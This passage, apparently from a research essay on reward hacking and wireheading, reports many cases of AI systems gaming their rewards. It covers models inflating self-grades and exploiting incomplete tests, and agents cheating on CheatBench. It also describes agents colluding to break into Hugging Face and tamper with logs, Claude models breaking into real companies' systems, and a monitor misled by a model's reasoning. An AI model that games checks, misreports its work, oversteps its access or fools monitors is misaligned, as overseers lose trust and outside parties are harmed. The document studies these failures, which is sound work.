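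Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function based on a system's beliefs has to interpret them correctly, and the way those beliefs are encoded may change as the system learns. They give the example of a system that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Its model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Belief-based rewards also need some observations that reveal whether the task is done. If the robot can never find out whether a patient is in pain, its beliefs won't reflect her actual pain, and the reward function can't make up for that.

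### Learning the goal from a signal that can be faked

Hibbard's agent needs descriptions of whatever it should care about, such as a person called John Smith and his health, and these must match something in the model it learns. This is hard when the model is a neural network its makers can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the utility function from a reward signal instead. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function rather than valuing the reward itself.

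Without further protection, this agent still cheats, by manipulating its evidence to favour a goal that is easier to satisfy. In one example, a chess-playing agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the hypothesis that losing is worth +1 fits the report, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1.

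Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions about any state s that an action could lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensors will report reward r. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of the state is r, given what the agent currently believes about the utility function. It may take an action only if, for every state that could result and every reward r,

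B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Suppose there are three possible rewards, −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea what a position is worth. C assigns each reward a probability of one third. If the sensor is rigged, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. Because these predictions differ, the constraint rules out rigging the sensor without anyone having to list it as a forbidden action.

The agent may take only actions that it doesn't expect to shift its beliefs about the utility function in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break the rule. Under this rule, the chess agent values losing at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral result. In a toy simulation with 20 states,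 an ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where a delusion produced the maximum reward signal. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only among states with accurate sensors.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not yet apply to a robot that takes many actions over time. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate, that at least one permitted action exists, and that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover accidental faults or tampering by other people. Finding a suitable starting set of utility functions remains an open problem.

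One candidate utility function values the reported reward itself. It fits every report equally well, whether the sensor is accurate or rigged, so no evidence from the sensor can count against it. An agent that believed it strongly enough would delude itself to achieve its goal. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little probability to matter, or that designers could restrict the candidates to functions that ignore the sensors' state.

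### Why cleverness may not correct the goal

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore rejects all stories in which an AI programmed to be friendly ends up harming people, finding the machines in them logically incoherent. Herd and colleagues quote him asking how an AI could be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet "so unsophisticated that its motivation code treats smiley faces as evidence" of human happiness. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the essay version, he predicts that such a machine would notice the flaw in its design and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer.

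Herd and colleagues answer that the machine's intelligence serves whatever its motivation system credits, as in Hibbard's 2001 plan. Contraception shows how this works in people. Many know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use birth control anyway. Tomasik describes humans as rebelling against the goals their genes "intended". Knowing what the desire was for gives them no reason to adopt those goals.

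Loosemore's prediction about self-repair has a similar problem. If an agent's goal is to produce smiley faces and it judges changes to itself by that goal, it will count a repair that devotes it to human happiness as a change for the worse, because it would then produce fewer smiley faces. What Loosemore calls incoherence is a mismatch between the machine's goal and its makers' intention, and the machine would fix it only if it already cared about that intention. He would be right about a machine built to care about it. The cooperative robot that treats its partner's wishes as unknown comes close, because it tries to discover such mismatches.

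As Herd and colleagues understand him, Loosemore also proposes giving motivational weight to a very large number of concepts, so that a sudden shift in the meaning of any one would barely affect the system's overall motivation. This would probably have prevented the molecular smiley-faces, which resemble happy people in only one respect. It offers less protection against a good simulation, which could match most of the concepts at once. If a robot weighed 20 concepts equally and a simulated patient satisfied 16 of them, the simulation would still get 80% of the credit.

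A commenter who answered Loosemore on LessWrong argued that the smiley-faces illustrate only one of many possible failures, and that nobody can guard against all of them by imagining exotic disasters one at a time. The commenter also recognised that Loosemore was claiming, more broadly, that certain features of an AI would tend to make it careful and benevolent. That claim deserves a separate answer, which depends on how the system comes to value things.

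### A robot that is not mistaken about anything

Consider a care robot that knows exactly what a simulation is. It has learned to value happy patients, and its concept gives a simulated happy patient a fraction p of the credit of a real one. The numbers here are invented. Helping a real patient costs 6 units of effort and earns 10, while running a simulation costs 3 units and earns 10 × p. The robot has 60 units of effort to spend on a shift:

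| How far the concept credits a simulation | 10 real patients helped | 20 simulations run | The robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.4 | 100 | 80 | Real patients |
| p = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| p = 0.6 | 100 | 120 | Simulations |

The robot prefers the simulation once p exceeds 0.5. As with the simulated rabbits, it values each real patient more but gets more credit per unit of effort from the simulations.

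None of the remedies prevents this choice. The robot follows the present-goal rule, and its present goal gives credit to simulations. A model-based utility function doesn't help either, since the robot's model correctly records which patients are simulated and the utility function gives them credit anyway. The constraint on actions would also allow the simulations if the reward the robot expects its sensors to report matches what it believes simulations are worth. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude exploiting a badly specified reward function from their definition of reward tampering, and they leave open how to specify a good one.

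Herd and colleagues suggest that defining goals carefully enough to exclude simulations may add relatively little to the already hard task of defining any worthwhile human goal. That seems optimistic, because the definition would have to exclude simulations that nobody has built yet without excluding a real patient who talks to the robot through a video screen.

Value learning can lower p, since a nurse who sees the simulations can withhold the reward. It works better still if the robot is unsure whether simulations count. Suppose p is now the robot's probability that people value simulated patients as much as real ones, and that otherwise people don't value them at all. At p = 0.6, running 20 simulations still has an expected value of 120. But the robot could use 6 units of effort to ask a nurse, leaving 54. That is enough for 18 simulations worth 180 if she says they count, or 9 real patients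 worth 90 if she says they don't. The expected value of asking is (0.6 × 180) + (0.4 × 90) = 144, which is more than 120, so the robot asks.

A robot whose concept gives simulations 60% of the credit has no such reason to ask, although it makes the same choice as the uncertain robot when nobody is available. Designers would want to know whether a learned value is a settled preference or a guess about what people want. The robot's behaviour during training may not show which it is, because the trainers may never have offered it a simulation.

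### The cost of looking ahead

All these remedies assume a system works out the consequences of its actions before it chooses, which takes a lot of computation. With 10 actions available at each step, a robot that looks 6 steps ahead has a million sequences to consider. A model-free learner compares 10 stored predictions and picks the highest. Everitt and Hutter noted in their 2018 report that developers often prefer model-free systems because they need less computation, though they also mentioned promising results for model-based ones.

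People use both methods. Herd and colleagues cite a proposal that learned predictions of reward help people "prune" their decisions, so they never think through most of the options. Someone choosing a restaurant doesn't imagine an evening at every place in town. These shortcuts let people attach value to very general ideas, including "truth" and "doing rewarding new things".

That efficiency weakens the case for the present-goal rule. The implant may appeal even to someone who judges it by her present goals, although the rule implies it should not. New pleasures have been rewarding before, so she may already value the idea of a new and easy one, and that value counts in the implant's favour when she accurately imagines life with it. Herd and colleagues think this may be why humans can be tempted by pleasures they have never experienced.

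They suggest a compromise in which a system uses learned shortcuts to choose its thoughts and full foresight to choose its actions, especially drastic ones such as altering its own motivation. On the ward, the robot could decide by habit which patient to think about next but would have to work through the consequences before it touched its own camera. This would catch many bad plans, as long as the system could tell which actions were drastic. It would help less with good plans that the robot never considers. If thoughts about simulations have been more rewarding than thoughts about a difficult patient, the robot may rarely evaluate a plan to help her.

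A system could avoid that bias by working through everything in full, but Herd and colleagues expect it would be at a severe disadvantage against one that used shortcuts to guide at least its thinking. They conclude that preventing a system from hacking its own motivation seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

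## Have trained systems been caught satisfying the proxy instead of the goal?

Trained systems have satisfied a proxy instead of the goal many times, and current AI agents still do it often. Their motivation is harder to establish. If the care robot pins up photographs because they earn reward, it might have a learned motivation to see smiles, or just a habit that was rewarded.

To test whether the robot is pursuing the photographs themselves or the reward they bring, researchers can separate the two. They could stop rewarding photographs and see whether the robot still makes an effort to collect them, or convince it that the nurses now reward something else and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Few studies have run either test.

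### Older cases from games and robotics

One early case comes from the work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) that also produced the backflips. A robot hand had to grasp objects while a person judged its attempts from a single camera angle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, recounts that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The team solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Training strengthened positions that looked like grasping because they earned reward, and nothing here suggests that the hand was trying to deceive anyone.

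The reward signal was at fault in that case, but a system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct one. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. This is better evidence of a learned motivation to pursue a proxy, because running past the coin earned nothing, but a fixed habit of running right would look much the same.

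The case closest to the pinned photograph comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods had. But Dharna and colleagues report that, in the recordings, the agent stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it. This makes the player hallucinate, so that the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as done. Here an image did replace the thing it depicted, but the image only had to pass the software's check, and the agent may have had no concept of the Oracle at all.

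Whidden wanted another agent to explore *Pokémon Red*, so he rewarded it whenever the screen looked unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first building but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Hibbard had predicted this kind of failure for agents that look for surprises. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

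### When people are the proxy

Chatbots can also satisfy the proxy instead of the goal, because people's approval helps determine their reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

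Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that OpenAI's written specification for its models has a section against flattery. OpenAI certainly did not want the update to behave as it did, but that doesn't show what the model's goals were. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. He found changes that could explain the flattery. If he was right, some of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could delete. OpenAI planned changes to both its training methods and its system prompts, which suggests that it thought both mattered.

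In a controlled 2024 study, Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate only the users who were susceptible to it. Selective manipulation is hard to notice. If one user in fifty were susceptible and testers checked the model's conversations with ten users chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten was susceptible.

Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human judgements made models better at convincing evaluators but not more correct. This is what one would expect if training favours matching the rater's beliefs over matching the truth. Training rewarded this behaviour, which could come from a model that wanted people to believe it or from one that had merely picked up persuasive habits.

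### Models that mark their own work

Some training methods have a model evaluate its own answers. If its score also determines its reward, the model could falsify the score without penalty. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) worked out what such a model should do and then tested the prediction.

Suppose the model can always give itself the top mark of 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Giving itself the top mark then beats honest work by at least 1 − r at every step, however much weight the model gives to the future. For example, let r be 0.2 and let each later reward count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always taking the top mark is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Doing one step of honest work and then taking the top mark forever is worth 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, which is lower by 0.8, or 1 − r. This is Ring and Orseau's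 reinforcement-learning agent again, in the special case where it is certain that it has a delusion box.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The experiment had three versions:

- **Control.** The model answers, and an external score is its reward.
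- **Honest.** The model answers and marks its answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model answers and marks its answer, and the mark is its reward.

Since the last two versions use the same prompts, any difference between them must come from the link between mark and reward. On summaries, the Selfgrade models' marks exceeded their real scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its real score stayed near 0.05, compared with a real score of 0.20 in the Control version. On film reviews, the excess was only about 0.20. In the Honest version, the excess was around zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic, but still about 0.55 for summaries.

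The link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 on summaries. The rest appears even without that link, and Africa and Ting call it overconfidence. Part of it may come from the external score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text. A good summary in different words would get a low score, even though a model would be right to rate it highly.

Africa and Ting also report that Mistral kept getting 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its marks, and they suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated marks as two sources of reward. This seems doubtful, since a correct answer added nothing to the reward in that version. Mistral could probably do single-digit arithmetic before the experiment and did not lose the ability.

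The experiment clearly shows that models learn to inflate their marks when training rewards it. It doesn't show a motivation that persists without the reward, and inflating a mark is about the simplest way to cheat. Africa and Ting recommend separating evaluation from reward, which removed the immediate incentive for these models. They warn that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its marks anyway, for instance to influence whether its makers release it.

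### Learning what the evaluator will accept

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how language models that cannot set their own scores learn during training what their evaluator will accept. They gave the models programming problems and rewarded them based on an incomplete set of automatic tests. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. A second, complete set of tests, whose results the models never received, measured whether the program worked.

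At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked it about them. They wanted to know whether it could tell that a solution was wrong, predict that the incomplete tests would accept it anyway, and explain the trick. Two other language models scored the replies. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the abilities appeared in this order:

| Training step | What the model had begun to do |
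| --- | --- |
| About 27 | Assess whether a solution is correct |
| About 47 | Predict what the incomplete tests accept |
| About 103 | Explain how to exploit the gap |
| About 164 | Cheat in at least a quarter of its own solutions, at two checks in a row |

By the end of training, 86% of the system's solutions passed the incomplete tests. Its success on the complete tests rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

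The model's reasoning about cheating also changed. At step 40 it treated 82% of the cheating solutions as correct, and at step 200 only 14%. Over the same period, the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. At first the model apparently mistook the trick for a solution, much as the robot mistakes a photograph for a patient, but later it used the trick while recognizing that it was wrong. This result doesn't support Loosemore's hope that a clever machine would notice such a flaw and correct itself, because the model noticed the flaw and kept cheating as training continued to reward it.

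Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at step 180 and changed the reward without telling it. When they blocked two of the three known tricks, it switched to the third, which made up 85–91% of its cheating. When they used the complete tests instead, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, though when questioned, the model still understood the gap as well as before. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they restored the incomplete ones, and cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps. It had originally taken 164 steps to reach that level.

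The honest reward had therefore stopped the behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. That knowledge isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. A programmer who learns that a test has a gap doesn't forget it when someone repairs the test, and knowing what tests accept also helps in passing complete ones. Beigi and colleagues call what they measured a capability, which a model can use for honest or dishonest purposes. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that has the goal of passing tests from one that has no such goal but whose habits training reshapes every few steps, because both would switch tricks whenever the reward changed. It also covers only programming problems with known tricks.

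The researchers identified directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities and removed them. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's ability to program hardly changed (61% to 59%). The abilities therefore seem to help cause the cheating, though ordinary failures also rose.

### Cheating that spreads

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, presents evidence that learning to fool programming tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Beigi and colleagues, models trained on programming tasks with tests that could be cheated went on to pretend to share their makers' aims, make up harmful goals and commit sabotage in unrelated tasks, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so.

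*'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an IBTimes UK article about the study, describes a remedy called inoculation prompting. When the researchers told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the serious misconduct almost disappeared. Anthropic says it now uses this method in training Claude. It does not consider the study's misaligned models dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect their behaviour, though this could change as models become more capable.

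The remedy changed the model's understanding of whether the trick was allowed. If the broader misconduct depends on that understanding, training must have taught more than a trick. Plausibly, a model that cheats while believing cheating is forbidden learns to be the sort of system that breaks rules. It has read a great deal of human writing, in which people who cheat on purpose are often dishonest in other ways too. This would change what the system pursues, but it need not make the system value the proxy, because a model can become generally untrustworthy without caring about test results.

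Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own models. Across saved versions of a model, a higher score for understanding how to cheat predicted worse answers to general questions unrelated to programming, and accounted for 77% of the variation. Both scores rise during training, so some of this correlation would appear even if they were unrelated. But the understanding appeared about 45 steps before the bad answers did. The researchers regard the correlation as a warning sign, not a complete causal explanation.

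### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of motivation so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The researchers changed models' beliefs about what earns reward and observed how the models behaved. They use "grader" for whatever does the scoring, such as a reward model.

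It would not have been enough to tell a model that graders like a certain style. If the model then adopted the style, it might have concluded that users liked it too, or the idea might simply have been on its mind. So the researchers set the grader against someone else:

1. They generated research papers, news articles and textbook passages describing invented facts, for example that graders prefer one way of writing a loop in a program while OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
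2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each copy used the first way.

The result is a single number:

grader gap = rate of the first way when the grader prefers it − rate of the first way when the grader opposes it

If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second copy 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored everyone's preferences would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

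Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of a model saved during a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether they set the grader against the user, the company's leadership or an invented European law. When they set these other authorities against one another, the gaps stayed close to zero. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

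In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish the task only by using it. Here too, the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. In another example, someone asked a late version for a random odd number, and a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4.

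The researchers checked the method on models whose inclinations they knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had trained to exploit its reward. It had a gap of 86 points on one measure, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers had also trained three other models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short programming tasks each favoured the party it had been trained to please.

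This is good evidence that the model learned a motivation attached to a proxy, the grader's approval. *Reward is not the optimization target* correctly says that a system need never come to value reward itself, but this model increasingly acted as if it did. The study leaves open why. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both valuing approval for its own sake and seeking it to avoid being changed. They also tested versions that had not been through safety training, so a released model may behave better. But they warn that it may have learned only that graders currently reward honesty, in which case it could stop behaving well when it thinks nobody is grading.

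### Opportunities to cheat

Researchers can also test finished products by giving them a difficult task and leaving a dishonest shortcut where they may find it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), produced for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, does this in ten categories. In one task, an agent in a competition has to work out from visual clues where somebody took a photograph. Data attached to the picture includes the name of a file with the reference coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the data, but opening the file counts as cheating. In another task, a manager assesses the agent's skill at designing proteins, and the agent can learn from a leftover log where a colleague keeps his designs.

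Nine current agents cheated at average rates between 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 78% (Grok 4.7). One agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote after seven rejected protein designs that it should not look at the colleague's work, and then opened the file in its very next step. The researchers also added a sentence to the instructions of four agents to see how much it helped:

| Agent | Original instructions | With "submit your own work" | With "Don't cheat!" |
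| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

No training reward depended on these episodes, so the agents already had the inclination to cheat. Its strength seems to vary a lot between agents. GPT-6 Astra stopped cheating because of two words telling it not to, which an agent with a strong drive to score well would be unlikely to do, so it probably cheated mostly because nobody had ruled it out. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept cheating even after it was told not to.

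The rates depend heavily on the circumstances. In several tasks, honest work could not succeed. The checker in the jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, and the protein checker accepts only planted designs. The researchers wanted to see what agents do when honest work is difficult, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where honest work can succeed. The wording of instructions also affects the rates. In a chess test by another group, Phan and colleagues replaced an instruction to beat the best chess programs with one about showing chess ability against other players. GPT-6 Astra's rate of consulting a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%, over twenty games in each case. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 42% to 97% when it ran in a different software framework.

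Agents that said they suspected the task was a test of their honesty cheated more often than the others, at 75% against 62%. The comparison is weak evidence either way on whether agents cheat less when they suspect they are being watched, because an agent can suspect the bait only after finding it, and agents that never found it had less chance to cheat.

The benchmark doesn't show how training produced the behaviour it measures, but Phan and colleagues describe events inside Anthropic that give a hint. The company undid part of a training run after its agents began addressing reviewers their instructions never mentioned and learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which are a proxy for honesty.

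### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July.

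According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days researching together how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

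According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead, according to noze's summary, that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Stealing solutions would still have given the agents real solutions to submit, but agents that already have a universal cheat and study the scorer are pursuing only the score, as if the care robot had moved on from photographs to investigating the software that counts smiles.

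The episode therefore looks more like a learned motivation attached to a proxy than any of the laboratory results do, except the one from Højmark and colleagues. The agents persisted for days, worked together, and did things that no test required. Phan and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), in which training on deliberately vulnerable tasks produced agents that attacked outside systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards.

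Still, METR inferred the motive from records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were falsified. The 700 attackers also aren't independent evidence, since they read each other's messages and may have followed the lead of a few. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious, preferably with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, the investigations should establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, neither of which is yet known for the Hugging Face attack.

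### What nobody has tested

In almost all these studies the proxy is a score, a test or somebody's approval. None of them shows a convincing image or simulation of a person to a system that has learned to care about people, whether from their choices or through social drives. The hallucinated Oracle looks most like such a case, but it fooled a line of code rather than a system that had learned to care about people. The simulated rabbits of Herd and colleagues therefore remain a thought experiment.

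Also, none of the studies varied how much effort the substitute saved. A system that accepts a simulated patient only when a real one takes a hundred times as much effort is very different from one that prefers the simulation when both take equal effort. The CheatBench tasks in which honest work never passes cannot distinguish the two, because no amount of honest effort succeeds in them.

Researchers have also not explored how large models behave during long absences of reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver from their grid and found that a learner with an internal reward model carried on. Beigi and colleagues replaced a flawed reward with a sound one. But none of the researchers cited here trained a language model on a proxy, stopped training it, let it act for a long time without a grader, and recorded which habits it kept even to its own disadvantage. Such an experiment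 would help distinguish a model that values the proxy from one that only complied with whoever rewarded it.

A first experiment on substitutes could use a chatbot instead of a robot. Researchers could have it divide its effort among several people who need help, tell it truthfully that some of them are simulated, and vary how much work each one takes. The results would be informative only if the chatbot believed what it was told, and a model trained in artificial scenes may reasonably doubt which of the people are real.

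## What happens when a system misjudges whether a scene is real?

A hospital robot that misjudges whether a scene is real might rush towards cries that come from a loudspeaker, or roll past a patient lying on the floor because it takes him for an actor in a fire drill. In both cases, the robot could care about patients as its makers intended and still be wrong about whether there is a patient.

### Taking a fake for the real thing

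Anyone who can supply a convincing fake can exploit a robot's good motives. A recorded cry could draw it away from a door it is watching, and a visitor who passes for a nurse could get it to hand over a patient's records. Stronger concern for patients would not prevent this, and might make the robot leave the door sooner.

A learned recogniser has blind spots partly because its training examples leave so many possible sortings open, as the earlier count showed. Another reason is that it adds up a great many small clues. A very simple recogniser for grey pictures of 65,536 pixels might multiply the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Suppose one picture's total is −3, which means a 5% probability that it shows a smile. If every pixel shifts by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, hardly anyone would see the difference,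 but the total rises by 65,536 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 6.6, and the probability rises to 97%. Real recognisers are far more complicated, but over such small changes they often behave enough like a sum for something similar to happen.

Accuracy figures can hide this, because testers usually measure accuracy on pictures that weren't chosen to fool the system. Suppose a recogniser errs on one picture in 10,000. Somebody who can try 20,000 unrelated pictures on it has an 86% chance of finding at least one it gets wrong, and can then reuse that picture.

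A uniform, a name or a login is also a proxy for a person. The robot could check the person's identity a second way, for example by phoning the ward desk. If an impostor gets past each check one time in 100, he gets past both one time in 10,000, provided the checks are independent. If he also controls the telephone, the checks are not independent.

Written evidence can mislead an AI judge in the same way. In a September 2026 assessment of several break-ins by its own models, Anthropic described giving the record of one break-in to a monitor, a version of Claude that checks other models' actions for dangerous conduct. The record included the offending model's reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about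 50%. The monitor had relied on the offending model's own description of its surroundings. A reward model that reads such explanations could presumably make the same mistake.

It is harder to tell how often images fool a model. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models control simulated robots, the camera images are not photorealistic, yet the models rarely mentioned that the scene was artificial. They may have mistaken it for real, or they may have noticed and seen no reason to mention it.

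### Taking the real thing for pretence

Most people accept things in pretence that they would object to in reality. A novelist may poison a character, and a trainee surgeon may botch an operation on a dummy. A system that learns its values from people will probably learn this exception too, and its good behaviour will then depend on telling pretend scenes from real ones. During a difficult task, it could also use the exception to dismiss an objection by deciding that nobody real is involved.

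Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, and were given no limits on where to look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

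In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems to be part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it took much of this back, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written. By then it had also found a fourth break-in, from January. The four models had drawn quite different conclusions:

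| Model | What it concluded about the systems it reached | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company, which was part of the exercise | It downloaded user records and deleted an account, then lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They belonged to a simulated internet | It published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed |
| An internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet | It broke into a company's systems, then recognised the company as real and stopped |
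| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated | It tried eight times to give up the task, but the command didn't work |

These findings come from the company that made the models, and they rely heavily on AI systems to classify what the models wrote. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Mythos 5's conclusion is the hardest to accept as an honest mistake. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run separately, and they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated the results of only 1% of its actions as real. Part of that gap is understandable, since the model in the run had been told that everything was simulated and the copies had not. The change in the model's answers during the run is more damaging. The researchers paused the run at many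 points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers admitted that they might. That share fell to about 15% within 200 more actions and was near zero when the model published the software.

The researchers also reran the moment of decision with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated one. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for interpreting its internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts that it had not written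 down, though these tools can produce false findings.

The internal research model tested its surroundings at length to find out whether the internet was real, and reached the wrong conclusion. When the researchers replayed this stretch, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. In July, Anthropic had interpreted the model's eventual decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but in reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

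When the researchers asked, Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of reruns without that evidence and 67% with it. A notice on the site that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a note in the model's instructions cut it to zero.

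Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suspects that its models may be biased towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because they spend much of their training in artificial scenes. Sound reasoning could also lead a system to assume that a scene is artificial. If 999 of every 1,000 scenes it has encountered were artificial, then evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real scene as in an artificial one raises the probability that this scene is real to only about 9%. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the scene was artificial. In one of them, it paid with a colleague's credit card. That scene was artificial, so the episode does not show whether Mythos 5 would have used a real card.

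### Good conduct in tests as a proxy

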